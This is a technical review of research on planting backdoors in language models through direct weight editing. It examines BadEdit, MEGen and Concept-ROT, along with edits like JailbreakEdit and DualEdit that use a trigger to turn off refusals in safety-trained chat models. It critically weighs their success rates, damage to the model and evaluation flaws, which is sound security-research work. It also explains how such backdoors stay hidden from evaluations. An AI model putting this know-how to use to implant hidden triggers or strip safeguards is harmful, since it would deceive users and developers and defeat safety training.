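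- CounterFact prompts about people's mother tongues, where it should produce "Hungarian"
- ConvSent, which asks for an opinion on some subject, where it should produce a negative reply

The BadEdit paper compares its method with three that plant backdoors by fine-tuning. BadNet trains the whole model on a mixture of clean and doctored examples, and LWP trains only some of the lower layers. Logit Anchoring, from *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021), keeps the model's outputs on clean data close to their original values while the model learns the trigger. In the main comparison, every method used the same 15 examples.

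BadEdit succeeded on 100% of triggered SST-2 inputs in both GPT2-XL and GPT-J when the prompt contained no worked examples. Its success rate was at least 99.8% on AGNews and CounterFact. On ConvSent, it was 96.4% in GPT2-XL and 96.9% in GPT-J. The unedited models gave the target answer to 5–7% of triggered inputs on ConvSent and to less than 0.1% on the other three tasks.

BadEdit hardly changed GPT-J's scores on inputs without the trigger, as the table shows. For the last two rows, Li and colleagues installed the SST-2 backdoor and then tested the model on question-answering datasets unrelated to the planted behaviour.

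| GPT-J, no trigger in the input | Unedited | BadEdit | BadNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 accuracy, no examples in the prompt | 64.22 | 64.33 | 59.63 |
| SST-2 accuracy, examples in the prompt | 92.66 | 92.55 | 49.08 |
| AGNews accuracy, no examples | 61.48 | 62.53 | 30.18 |
| AGNews accuracy, examples in the prompt | 68.90 | 68.87 | 37.59 |
| CounterFact accuracy, no examples | 44.53 | 45.45 | 11.11 |
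| CoQA exact match | 55.60 | 55.50 | 37.50 |
| ZsRE accuracy | 38.88 | 38.57 | 24.84 |

The results for GPT2-XL were similar, and its largest fall in accuracy was 0.59 points, on CounterFact. On ConvSent, where no single reply is correct, Li and colleagues compared each model's answers before and after the edit. The similarity was 97.83 out of 100 for GPT2-XL and 95.59 for GPT-J, while the three fine-tuned versions of GPT-J scored below 12. The replies were at most 30 tokens long, so these scores are weak evidence about longer text.

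Some of the small gains in the table may come from the clean half of the edit. AGNews accuracy rose by about a point when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it contained some, which would make sense if the edit had taught the model a little about how to answer.

On GPT-J, BadEdit took 380 seconds and BadNet took 16,190. BadNet used the full training set in this comparison, as it did in the one where BadEdit took 120 seconds on GPT2-XL. With only 15 examples, BadNet took 200 seconds on GPT2-XL, so most of the time saved comes from using less data. The main difference with 15 examples is in how well the backdoor works, since BadNet then succeeded on only 73.65% of triggered inputs. BadEdit's time also excludes estimating $C_0$, for which Li and colleagues reused statistics that Meng and colleagues had already computed from 100,000 Wikipedia samples.

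### Weaker results in the appendix

Li and colleagues repeated the four tasks on three larger models, Falcon-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. Attack success stayed above 91% in every case. CounterFact accuracy fell by 3.17% on Falcon-7B, 2.29% on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.12% on LLaMA-2-13B. On SST-2 the largest fall was 1.63%, on LLaMA-2-13B. Li and colleagues don't give the accuracies behind these percentages, which may be relative losses, since they use the same notation for relative losses elsewhere in the paper. If CounterFact accuracy on Falcon-7B was around 45%, as on GPT-J, a relative loss of 3.17% would be about 1.4 points. The losses are modest even if the figures are percentage points, but they are several times those in the tables for the main experiments.

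The larger models also needed more examples. With 5 to 11 texts, the backdoor worked considerably better on GPT2-XL than on the 13B model, and the difference became small only towards 15 texts. A few more examples are easy to collect, so this hardly changes the effort of installing the backdoor. But it suggests that the trigger's keys, or the way later layers respond to the new value, vary more in the larger model.

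Common words made worse triggers than rare ones. On GPT2-XL with few batches, two everyday words worked on less than 6% of SST-2 inputs, while most rare words and phrases worked on more than 94%. With more batches, the everyday words reached 87% and 92%, still below the near-perfect rates for rare ones. Li and colleagues suggest that common words are hard to tie to a single output because the model has already learned them well and uses them in many contexts.

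MEMIT's formula would predict this, since it gives keys in crowded directions only part of their new value. The formula would also predict that a common trigger does more damage. Li and colleagues report success rates for each trigger but no clean scores, so the second prediction remains untested.

The most informative test of what the edit stores is to change the answer word. Li and colleagues planted the SST-2 backdoor with the label "Negative" and, at test time, asked the model to use "Bad" for the same class. The backdoor's success rate fell by 38.5 points on GPT2-XL and 41.7 on GPT-J without examples in the prompt, and by 27.8 and 20.8 points with them. Rewording the rest of the prompt lowered it much less on SST-2, by at most 7.5 points, but on AGNews GPT-J's rate fell by 18.2 points.

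So the planted rule is partly to write one particular word, not only to judge the review negative, because the search for values raised that word's probability. The success rate after the change was still between 58% and 79%, which might mean that the edit also shifted the model's broader judgement. But Li and colleagues don't report how often an unedited model answers "Bad" under the new wording, so some of these successes may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

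BadEdit also tested the edit at different layers of GPT2-XL, which has 48. Clean accuracy on SST-2 barely changed wherever the edit was made. The backdoor's success rate was close to 100% from about a third to three-quarters of the way up, and clearly lower in the first ten layers and the last five. This wide range of effective layers fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the traced location of a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

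BadEdit writes its new value at the trigger's position, and attention in later layers has to carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Edits to the last few layers probably fail because too few layers remain to carry it there.

### An upper bound on storage

Li and colleagues list 200 million changed parameters for GPT-J, the size of three matrices, but the policy needs far less room than that. Fifteen triggered and fifteen clean texts supply at most 30 keys per layer, so the total change to each matrix has rank at most 30, however many batches the experimenter uses. At 20,480 numbers for each rank-one change, that makes

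$$30 \times 20{,}480 \times 3 \approx 1.8 \text{ million}$$

free numbers, or 0.03% of the model's parameter count. For GPT2-XL, whose vectors are smaller, the same calculation gives 720,000.

The SST-2 edit needs less than this. Li and colleagues used only five clean texts for that task, because all their clean examples were positive reviews and they wanted to avoid teaching the model to answer "Positive". That leaves 20 keys and about 1.2 million numbers. Many of these numbers are not independent, because the method derives the values for all three layers from a single target vector for each text, spreading one required change over the layers. Someone with the clean model, the texts, the method and $C_0$ could rebuild the 30-key edit from 30 target vectors of 4,096 entries, about 123,000 numbers.

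Half of those vectors belong to the clean texts. The other half all produce the same answer, so they probably overlap a good deal. These figures are all upper bounds on what this method writes. They don't establish a minimum, and a different method might store the same rule in far less space.

### Scores near chance and a missing control

The standard validation set of SST-2 contains 872 sentences, of which 444 are positive. A model that always answers "Positive" therefore scores 50.92%, and one that always answers "Negative" scores 49.08%. Before editing, neither model did the task well without examples in the prompt. GPT2-XL scored 57.80% and GPT-J scored 64.22%.

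That limits how much damage the test can reveal. Two of the fine-tuned versions of GPT2-XL scored exactly 50.92%, probably because they gave the same answer to every input, yet losing the task entirely lowered the score by only 6.9 points. Smaller damage could easily go unnoticed. When BadEdit leaves GPT2-XL at 57.80%, the edit may have done no harm, or it may have disturbed an ability the model barely had.

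The test is much more informative with worked examples in the prompt. Unedited GPT-J then scored 92.66%, so a collapse to guessing would lower the score by more than 40 points. The edited model lost 0.11 points, a net loss of one correct answer on 872 sentences. More than one answer may have changed, because Li and colleagues don't count new errors and corrections separately. But serious damage to sentiment classification would be very hard to reconcile with this score. AGNews scores also have room to fall, since guessing among four topics gives 25%. These scores are the main evidence of low damage on the target tasks, and they are fairly good evidence.

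The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker. BadNet reduced GPT-J's exact-match score on CoQA from 55.60 to 37.50, but the backdoor may not have caused all of this 18-point loss. Fine-tuning a whole model on a handful of short film reviews could damage question answering even if none of the reviews contained a trigger. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the same model in the same way on clean reviews only, so their result can't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of narrow fine-tuning. Later studies included this control.

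Two of Li and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning itself causes a good part of the loss. On GPT2-XL, CoQA fell by 11.1 points after BadNet training on 15 examples and by 12.9 points after training on all 67,349. Because the loss barely grew with thousands of times more triggered text, it looks more like an effect of pulling the model towards a narrow task than an effect of the trigger, although they also trained less aggressively on the larger set. Logit Anchoring, meanwhile, raised GPT-J's AGNews accuracy, with examples in the prompt, from 68.90% to 76.09%. Since fine-tuning can raise clean scores by seven points, a raw difference from the unedited model doesn't isolate the trigger's effect.

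BadEdit also had more protection against damaging the model's general abilities, because its preservation constraint is built from 100,000 samples of general text. BadNet and LWP had nothing comparable, and Logit Anchoring anchors the model only on the clean data it receives, which here was a few examples of the target task. Fine-tuning with some general text mixed in would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment shows that BadEdit beats these three methods when data is scarce, but not that writing weights directly is inherently less harmful than training.

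Li and colleagues provide little evidence about unrelated abilities. They tested these only for the SST-2 backdoor, on two datasets of short-answer questions in English. They did not measure perplexity, or performance on code, arithmetic or other languages, which a constraint estimated from Wikipedia may protect less well. The limitations they list concern the backdoor more than the damage to the model. They had tried only fairly simple tasks and targets, and they expected the method to struggle with more intricate triggers, such as whole sentences or grammatical patterns.

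### Independent re-runs

Three other groups have run BadEdit. The two that tested GPT2-XL also found near-perfect success, but results on newer models vary widely. For the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the original code and default settings, with no examples in the prompt. On SST-2, they measured success rates of 99.54% for GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), 88.57% for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 60.69% for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

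About half of the reviews in SST-2 are negative, so an accurate model with no backdoor would give the target answer, "Negative", about half the time. The edited models did the same without the trigger, so this rate doesn't show that the attack was not stealthy, although Li, Huang and colleagues took it as a sign of that. The baseline with the trigger is also near 50%, since an unedited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answered "Negative" to 53.12% of triggered inputs. The edited version did so for 60.69%. If it still labeled the negative reviews correctly, the trigger flipped only about 23% of the positive ones. By the same calculation, a rate of 88.57% means that the trigger flipped about 78% of them.

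A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), used a stricter measure that counts only inputs the model classifies correctly without the trigger and whose label is not already the target. By this measure, BadEdit succeeded on SST-2 for 20.7% of inputs with Llama-3.2-1B, 1.7% with Llama-3.2-3B and 10.9% with Qwen3-4B. On AGNews, the rates for the same three models were 0%, 40% and 0%. The AGNews figures probably rest on very few inputs, since several rates in that experiment match small fractions such as 2/5, 4/27 and 5/27.

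The proposed explanations don't fit all of these results. Li, Huang and colleagues argue that larger models resist the edit because their parameters are redundant, but their larger models were also the ones with chat training, and Li and colleagues had reported 98.69% success on the 13B base model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* suggests that newer models are deeper and dilute an edit confined to two layers. But its three models have 16, 28 and 36 layers, all fewer than GPT2-XL's 48, and the original experiments also edited only two layers of LLaMA-2-7B and reached 97.55% success.

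*Lethe* (2025), which presents a defence against backdoors, reports that BadEdit succeeded on 98.4% of triggered SST-2 inputs for GPT2-XL and on 100% for the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1. These results make it even less likely that newer models are generally resistant to BadEdit. Most plausibly, BadEdit can work on newer models, but settings that suit one model fail on another. The re-runs differ in models, prompts and edited layers all at once, so none of them isolates the cause of the different results.

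The same experiments tested ROME and MEMIT on the backdoor task without BadEdit's additions. On SST-2, these plain methods succeeded on at least 99.5% of triggered inputs for GPT2-XL and Llama-2, and on 90.3% and 94.9% for DeepSeek-R1. A factual editor can therefore install this kind of backdoor with little or no adaptation. BadEdit's additions might still help clean accuracy, which on GPT2-XL was 87.3% after BadEdit and about 58% after either plain method.

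That gap is hard to interpret, though. Li and colleagues had measured 57.80% for the unedited GPT2-XL without examples in the prompt and 86.12% with them. The plain methods may therefore have done no damage, and BadEdit's higher score may reflect a different prompt or its training on correct answers. On the two newer models, BadEdit's advantage over the plain methods was 1.4 to 6.6 points.

*Lethe* doesn't list the unedited models' accuracy beside these scores. Neither does *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, where the edited Llama-3.2-3B scored 49.9% on SST-2, no better than guessing. Li, Huang and colleagues report no clean accuracy for BadEdit. So the re-runs test how well the backdoor works, but they can't confirm that BadEdit does little harm to the model. That claim still depends on the original before-and-after scores.

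## Free-text outputs and topics as triggers

Most of the BadEdit backdoors produce one fixed word after a rare string. A policy such as "when the conversation turns to ancient history, reply with hostility" has a broader trigger and a more varied output, so it might require changing more of the weights and do more damage to the model. Qiu and colleagues tested more varied outputs with MEGen, which plants backdoors that produce free text in chat models. Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025) tested broader triggers in *Concept-ROT* by using a topic as the trigger.

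### One key for thirty examples

MEGen puts its trigger in the instruction, the part of the prompt that tells the model what to do. The trigger is an ordinary word that a smaller language model picks to fit the sentence. The planted output is a suggestive phrase that turns the reply towards a dangerous subject, and the model then generates the rest of the reply freely.

To build the edit, Qiu and colleagues join the trigger to the word or words before it and append a text from the target task, such as a film review or a news article. They do this with 5 to 30 texts, pair each with the same target phrase, and write all the pairs into the model in one MEMIT batch update. Unlike BadEdit, the method does not also write correct answers for untriggered inputs.

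The examples add less to the edit than their number suggests. A language model reads from left to right, so the key at the trigger can't depend on the text that follows. Since the words up to the trigger are the same in every example, all the examples share one key $k$. With $n$ examples and an average residual $\bar r$, MEMIT's batch formula then reduces to

$$\Delta = \frac{n}{1+ns}\,\bar r\,(C_0^{-1}k)^{T}, \qquad s = k^{T}C_0^{-1}k$$

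This edit is rank-one however many examples it uses. With $n$ examples, the layer adds a fraction $ns/(1+ns)$ of the average residual at the trigger. If $s$ is 1, that fraction is 1/2 with one example, 5/6 with five and 30/31 with thirty. Qiu and colleagues found that success hardly depended on the number of examples, and concluded that a few are enough to form a stable link.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the main model tested, the column vector has 4,096 entries and the row vector 11,008, so 15,104 numbers describe the change to each edited layer. BadEdit's film-review backdoor, whose trigger could appear anywhere in the text, used up to 20 keys per layer for a one-word output. MEGen's trigger has a fixed place in a fixed instruction, so it needs only one key. The number of keys an edit has to write depends on the variety of contexts, not on the length of the output.

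The shared key also limits what conditions can activate the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues describe the backdoor as combining a trigger with a task, so that the planted behaviour appears only when both are present. But the edited layer returns nearly the same value for the trigger whatever text follows it. The review or article can therefore affect the behaviour only later, when the model combines that value with the rest of the prompt.

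### Where the text comes from

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about eight kilobytes, the size of a few pages of plain English, so it is large enough to contain paragraphs of text. The outputs are better evidence than the vector's size that the model composes most of the text.

Qiu and colleagues describe three patterns in the model's output. The model may reproduce the full target phrase and continue on related subjects, keep only part of the phrase's sentence structure, or drop the phrase and write similar content. One summary named the subject of the news article, described his career and then became hostile towards him. The edit used the same target phrase for all articles, so those details must have come from the article and from what the model had learned before the edit.

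The edit therefore sets a value at the trigger that makes a certain opening or subject likely, and the model writes the rest with its existing abilities. Each word the model produces becomes part of the context for the next one, so a change at the start can affect much of the reply. Qiu and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurred, so it is unclear how far the edit stored a particular phrase and how far it stored a more general change of subject.

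A longer output does not increase the size of the edit. A longer output might still cause more damage if steering a chat model away from its usual reply takes a larger residual than changing a label, because the disturbance grows with the square of the residual. Neither BadEdit nor MEGen compares residuals for short and long outputs.

### What free text cost the model

Qiu and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat on SST-2, AGNews, CounterFact questions, summarisation of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and named-entity recognition (finding the people, places and organisations in a news text). They used about a thousand inputs per task. The figures here come from their August 2024 preprint.

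With no worked examples in the prompt, the planted content appeared in at least 99.8% of triggered inputs on both classification tasks, in about 94% on CounterFact with 5 to 20 editing examples, and in 91.6% to 98% of summaries. Success was less stable when the prompt contained worked examples, ranging on AGNews from 98.6% with five editing examples to 66.7% with fifteen. Qiu and colleagues suggest that worked examples make the context more complex. If those examples come before the trigger, they would also change its key.

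Installation took between 37 and 243 seconds. In a further test, GPT-3.5 rewrote the instruction in 100 ways, and Qiu and colleagues chose a new trigger and installed a new backdoor for each version. Average success was 99.2% on SST-2 and 94.5% on AGNews. The procedure therefore works for many instructions, but since each version got its own edit, the test does not show whether a single backdoor still works when the instruction is reworded.

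Some of the clean scores on LLaMA-2 appear below, together with results for a second chat model, Baichuan2-7B.

| Model and task | Editing examples | Clean score before | Clean score after | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, summaries (ROUGE-1) | 10 | 28.01 | 27.61 | 96.20 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-2, summaries (ROUGE-1) | 20 | 28.01 | 26.97 | 98.00 | 1.40 |
| LLaMA-2, CounterFact | 20 | 33.92 | 35.03 | 93.99 | 0.10 |
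| Baichuan2, CounterFact | 30 | 42.44 | 41.94 | 83.08 | 0.00 |
| Baichuan2, SST-2 | 5 | 89.90 | 70.75 | 99.77 | 0.45 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Across all edit sizes, it fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points, or at most 4% of the original score. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, fell from 8.78 to between 8.06 and 8.42, a relative loss of up to 8%. These losses are modest, and they are more informative than a classification score because the model can make mistakes at many points in a summary. But word overlap is a crude measure of quality, because a summary can become less coherent while keeping most of its matching words.

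Qiu and colleagues describe the falls on SST-2 and AGNews as slight. They also report a general improvement in recognising entities, but the unedited model scored only 1.7 to 15.5 on the four entity types, so this test could show little damage. The gain on CounterFact is about one answer in a hundred and may be chance. Training on correct answers might explain a gain with BadEdit, but it can't explain this one because MEGen's edit contains no correct answers.

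Oddly, accuracy on SST-2 was 90.13% after edits with 10, 15, 20 and 30 examples, and the score on each of the four entity types also stayed the same across these edits. The shared key could explain part of this, since extra examples barely change the strength of the edit once it is close to its maximum. But extra examples do change the residual, and success on AGNews varied by more than 20 points across the same edits. Qiu and colleagues don't comment on the repeated scores.

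The summaries have the highest false trigger rate, 1.4%. That isn't negligible for a hidden policy, because roughly one ordinary summary in 70 would contain planted content without any trigger. The backdoor may not have caused all of these cases, since news articles often concern violence and crime, and the unedited model has no published rate on the same test. The rate could also understate false triggers in everyday use, because Qiu and colleagues measured it on inputs without the trigger word, and ordinary users might well type that word in some other sentence. They argue that the model responds only to the trigger and the preceding word together, but they didn't test the trigger after other words.

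### The loss on Baichuan2

Baichuan2's clean performance fell from 89.90% to 70.75% after an edit with only five examples, by far the largest such drop in the MEGen experiments. The model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless write in the preprint's abstract that the method maintains performance on clean data, and they count Baichuan2 as a case where it continues to perform well. The abstract of the 2025 conference version contains no claim about clean performance.

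False triggers can explain very little of the lost accuracy. The reported percentages match the usual evaluation set of 872 sentences, with correct answers falling from 784 to 617. A false trigger rate of 0.45% corresponds to four sentences, so at least 163 of the 167 lost answers have another cause. This edit would look nearly perfect in an evaluation that reported only attack success and false triggers.

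The fixed instruction is one possible explanation. Even without the trigger, the instruction contains the word that would precede it, and the next word's key may resemble the trigger's key. Any shift that leaks onto that next word is the same for every review, because the review comes afterwards. A leak too weak to produce the planted phrase could then push every answer in the same direction. If so, rewording the instruction should remove most of the damage, which would be easy to check. The edit might also have damaged the model's ability to judge sentiment, or made it answer in a form the scoring didn't accept. After further training on SST-2, the edited and unedited versions scored the same, which fits all of these explanations.

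Baichuan2 lost only half a point on CounterFact, although that edit used six times as many examples. The loss therefore varied far more with the model and task than with the number of examples. The kind of output can't explain the difference between the two Baichuan2 edits either, since both plant free text.

### How a topic can act as a key

Someone can ask about a topic, such as computer science, without naming it, and the clues may be spread across a paragraph. Attackers who poison training data quickly went from using only words as triggers to using concepts too, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). For example, they can blend a concept into training texts that all carry the label they want, so that the model learns to associate the concept with that label.

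With model editing, the attacker has to find the key for the association directly. By the time a model has read a prompt, attention has gathered information about the prompt's subject, and the internal vectors tend to reflect it. Grimes and colleagues therefore look for a direction in key space along which prompts about the topic score higher than other prompts. They use a vector along that direction as the key in a rank-one edit. This key has as many entries as the key for a rare string, so a broad condition takes no more storage than a narrow one. The model can already recognise the topic and write the output before the edit.

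A key for a topic separates inputs less cleanly than a key for a rare string. The string is either present or absent, but prompts can relate to computer science to varying degrees, and the scores of on-topic and off-topic prompts can overlap. *Concept-ROT* identifies this overlap as a source of errors and treats the scale of the key as a way to narrow the trigger.

The ROME update shows why scaling works. Suppose the key is $\alpha u$, where $u$ is the topic's direction and $\alpha$ is its scale. An input with key $k$ then receives the residual multiplied by

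$$g(k) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{u^{T}C^{-1}k}{u^{T}C^{-1}u}$$

The second factor is the input's score for the topic, and $\alpha$ is the score at which the layer adds the full residual. Doubling $\alpha$ halves the shift for every input, so only inputs with high scores still change the model's behaviour. For the same residual, doubling $\alpha$ also cuts the disturbance to a quarter. Narrowing the trigger therefore disturbs other inputs less but misses weaker examples of the topic.

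To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the scores of on-topic and off-topic prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres four standard deviations apart, and 1% of prompts are on the topic. If the planted behaviour appears whenever a score is above the midpoint, then out of 10,000 prompts it appears for 98 of the 100 on-topic ones and about 225 of the 9,900 others. Most activations are therefore false, even though the false trigger rate is only 2.3%. Raising the cut-off by one standard deviation reduces the false activations to about 13, but the behaviour then fails to appear for 16 of the on-topic prompts. When a topic rarely comes up, a seemingly low false trigger rate may still be too high to keep the backdoor hidden.

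### Whether a broader trigger costs more

The disturbance formula predicts that it does. Because each ordinary key shifts by $g(k)$ times the residual, the total disturbance is

$$|r|^2\sum_i g(k_i)^2$$

If every on-topic key receives the full shift, a topic that is ten times as common contributes ten times as much to this sum. Leaks, the smaller shifts that other keys receive, can contribute just as much. If 1% of ordinary keys receive the full shift and the other 99% receive a tenth of it, each group contributes almost exactly half of the total. A meaningless string used as a trigger hardly occurs in ordinary text, so nearly all of the disturbance it causes comes from leaks.

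Part of the disturbance from a topic trigger is the backdoor working as the attacker intended. If the trigger topic is computer science, changed answers about it harm the user but are what the attacker wanted. To measure damage to the rest of the model, an experimenter has to exclude on-topic inputs, which is difficult with standard benchmarks because they cover many subjects. A small fall in a benchmark average could come entirely from the backdoor activating. If 3% of the questions concern the trigger topic and the model usually gets 70% of them right, a backdoor that makes it answer them all wrong lowers the average by 2.1 points without harming anything else.

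Grimes and colleagues claim that editing can install more complex behaviours than a link from one word to a fixed output. *Concept-ROT* plants the fixed answer "No." and averages success and benchmark scores over eight concepts on three models. This design is useful because it varies the trigger while keeping the output simple, the reverse of MEGen. However, the averages can't show whether broad concepts damage the model more than narrow ones. Testing that would require comparing each concept's drop in score on off-topic questions with how often the concept occurs in ordinary text and how well its direction separates on-topic from off-topic prompts. With eight concepts, the trend would have to be strong to stand out from other differences between them.

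Comparing word triggers doesn't settle the matter either. The BadEdit tests of common and rare words lack clean scores. MEGen's triggers are ordinary words and succeed almost every time on classification tasks with LLaMA-2, probably because their place in the instruction keeps the key stable. Even common words can be narrow conditions, so breadth depends on the whole context that produces the key. One such narrow trigger caused the 19-point loss on Baichuan2, so it is hard to predict from a condition's breadth alone how much an edit will harm the model.

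## Turning off refusals in safety-trained chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a backdoor that makes a model comply has to override behaviour already stored in the model's weights. Four groups have tried to do this by model editing. In *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) presented JailbreakEdit, which links the trigger to a range of openings that agree to the request. Jiang and colleagues designed DualEdit to make agreement more likely and refusal less likely at the same time. SteerEdit, by Yin and colleagues, shifts the model's internal state in a direction associated with compliance. In *Rejection-to-Acceptance Transition*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) move that state from a region associated with refusing to one associated with accepting.

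The edits are quick to install. JailbreakEdit took 16 seconds on a model with seven billion parameters, and DualEdit takes about a minute. It is harder to establish how well they work and how much they degrade the model, because the results depend heavily on the test prompts, the grader and the benchmark.

### An agreeable opening with the refusal intact

Chen and colleagues adapted ROME to link a trigger to one word of agreement. The edit could make the model produce that word, but often could not make it answer the request. On Llama-2-7B, the edit succeeded on 51.8% of triggered requests from the DAN (Do-Anything-Now) collection and 37.0% of those from the DNA (Do-Not-Answer) collection. Many of the failures were cases of safety fallback, in which the model first agreed and then refused.

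Fallback, in which the model starts to comply and then refuses, shows how little such an edit stores. The new value makes certain first words likely but leaves most of whatever produces refusals intact. The harmful request also stays in the context, so the model can react to it again at every new token. In the MEGen experiments, the rest of the reply often followed from a changed opening, but here the model has been trained to return to refusing.

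Jiang and colleagues tracked the probability of refusal words through the reply. With the older editing methods, it often rose between about the tenth and twenty-seventh tokens, while the model's attention to the trigger fell after the first few tokens. With DualEdit, the probability stayed low and attention to the trigger stayed higher. This fits the explanation above, but doesn't prove that the change in attention caused the change in behaviour.

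Results from Yin and colleagues make it possible to separate the opening from what follows. They used StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests with a strict scoring rubric. Their fallback rate is the gap between agreeable openings and successes, so adding the success rate back gives the share of agreeable openings. On Llama-3-8B with the trigger, the figures are:

| Edit | Agreeable opening | Success under the rubric | Fallback |
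|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakEdit | 55.9 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| DualEdit | 45.9 | 37.2 | 8.7 |
| SteerEdit | 56.3 | 53.5 | 2.8 |

JailbreakEdit and SteerEdit change the first words of the answer almost equally well, so nearly all of the difference between them arises later in the answer. The calculation is rough, because a successful answer may open with a phrase that isn't on the list, and a vague or evasive answer counts as fallback even if the model never refuses. But the table suggests that an edit can make a model begin by agreeing without making it comply.

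The second policy need not require more storage. DualEdit uses ROME's update in one layer and stores a different value of the same length, so on LLaMA-2-7B it takes 15,104 numbers, the same as a plain ROME edit.

SteerEdit changes more layers. In each layer, it writes the same direction for every example, so the change is again rank-one. For LLaMA-2-7B, about 240,000 numbers specify all the changes, less than 0.004% of the model's parameter count. As with MEGen, the model itself generates the content of the answer.

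### Rates before and after DualEdit

Jiang and colleagues tested three chat models on the DAN, DNA and Misuse collections. An automatic classifier sorted the answers into six types, and only direct compliance counted as success. The figures below are percentages, with the unedited model first and the edited model second.

| Model and prompts | Success with trigger | Compliance without trigger | Reported fallback |
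|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, DAN | 14.87 → 81.28 | 15.38 → 16.73 | 84.62 → 18.21 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, DNA | 4.08 → 75.32 | 4.66 → 4.82 | 95.63 → 26.82 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Misuse | 13.83 → 81.63 | 14.51 → 4.61 | 90.25 → 37.64 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, DAN | 30.92 → 88.07 | 33.55 → 20.45 | 75.16 → 28.40 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, DNA | 7.69 → 87.59 | 9.10 → 11.72 | 93.71 → 30.34 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Misuse | 22.33 → 59.12 | 24.57 → 18.23 | 82.52 → 53.59 |
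| Qwen2.5-7B, DAN | 11.51 → 75.42 | 30.95 → 18.29 | 92.46 → 26.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DNA | 6.93 → 74.48 | 13.27 → 14.12 | 91.83 → 26.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Misuse | 14.14 → 65.74 | 24.01 → 14.36 | 82.56 → 33.15 |

DualEdit raised the attack success rate by 37 to 80 percentage points and beat the older edits in almost every comparison. On LLaMA-2-7B with DAN prompts, for instance, it beat JailbreakEdit, which reached 67.95%, and MEMIT, which reached 73.71%.

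The fallback column is less trustworthy because it seems to count plain refusals as well as safety fallback. Unedited LLaMA-2-7B scores 95.63% on DNA, but it refuses nearly everything, so it can hardly have begun 96% of its answers by agreeing. The fallback measure also overlaps with the success measure. For the edited LLaMA-3.1-8B on DAN, the two rates add up to 116%, so at least 16% of answers counted as both.

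The fall in this column therefore combines fewer plain refusals with fewer reversals, so its size is weak evidence of how often a model reverses partway through a response. On the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B, DualEdit instead had a higher fallback rate than JailbreakEdit on all three collections, for example 47.06% against 34.45% on DNA.

### Different prompts and different graders

In tests by Yin and colleagues, JailbreakEdit's success rate on Llama-3-8B was 68.2% on DAN and 26.7% on StrongREJECT. They describe grading every prompt collection with the same rubric and the same judge, a small OpenAI model, so the gap comes from the prompts.

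Much of the gap between the two prompt sets existed before the edit. By this rubric, 35.4% of DAN prompts and 1.0% of StrongREJECT prompts already succeeded against unedited Llama-3-8B. JailbreakEdit therefore added 32.8 percentage points on DAN and 25.7 on StrongREJECT, a much smaller difference than the raw rates suggest. As a share of the prompts that had failed against the unedited model, the gain was still larger on DAN, at about half, than on StrongREJECT, at about a quarter. StrongREJECT prompts ask for specific information, and an answer that merely sounds willing scores poorly on them.

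To see the effect of the grader, it helps to compare the same model on the same collection in two papers. The unedited models are best for this because no difference in editing can interfere. These are their compliance rates without the trigger:

| Unedited model and prompts | Jiang and colleagues' classifier | Yin and colleagues' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, DAN | 15.38 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, DNA | 4.66 | 11.2 |
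| LLaMA-2-7B, Misuse | 14.51 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAN | 30.95 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DNA | 13.27 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Misuse | 24.01 | 11.1 |

For both models, the rubric gives higher rates on DAN and DNA and lower rates on Misuse. Because the pattern is consistent, it probably comes more from the scoring than from random variation, although differences in how the two groups generated the answers could also contribute. No single correction factor would convert one paper's rates into the other's.

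The differences can be even larger after editing. DualEdit on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 74.48% of triggered DNA prompts in its own paper but on 35.4% in the later comparison. On Misuse, the figures are 65.74% and 35.0%. The grader may not explain the whole gap, since Yin and colleagues reran the edit and may have done so less well than its inventors. On LLaMA-2-7B with DAN prompts, the two papers report nearly the same rate (81.28% and 80.5%).

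Part of that later comparison may also mix scores from different graders. For JailbreakEdit on LLaMA-2-7B, the success rates on DAN, DNA and Misuse, with and without the trigger, match those in the DualEdit paper after rounding. Two different scoring methods would be very unlikely to agree on all six numbers, so the later table may reuse earlier scores. If so, they can't safely be compared with the neighbouring rows.

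In Jiang and colleagues' tests, unedited Qwen2.5-7B complied with 30.95% of DAN prompts, but with only 11.51% once they added the trigger, which should have no effect on an unedited model. Yin and colleagues found almost no such effect (41.3% and 42.6%). A compliance rate that shifts by 19 points before any editing is an unreliable baseline for judging small changes afterwards.

### Behaviour without the trigger

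Without the trigger, compliance on DAN fell from 33.55% to 20.45% after LLaMA-3.1-8B was edited, and from 30.95% to 18.29% after Qwen2.5-7B was edited. Based on these figures, the edited models refused many requests that the originals had answered, although Jiang and colleagues describe compliance without the trigger as low and comparable to that of the unedited models.

The edit changed behaviour unrelated to the trigger by 13 points, so it failed to preserve that behaviour. The change looks like a success in a table where lower numbers are better, and a test that only measures whether the edited model has become less safe would miss it.

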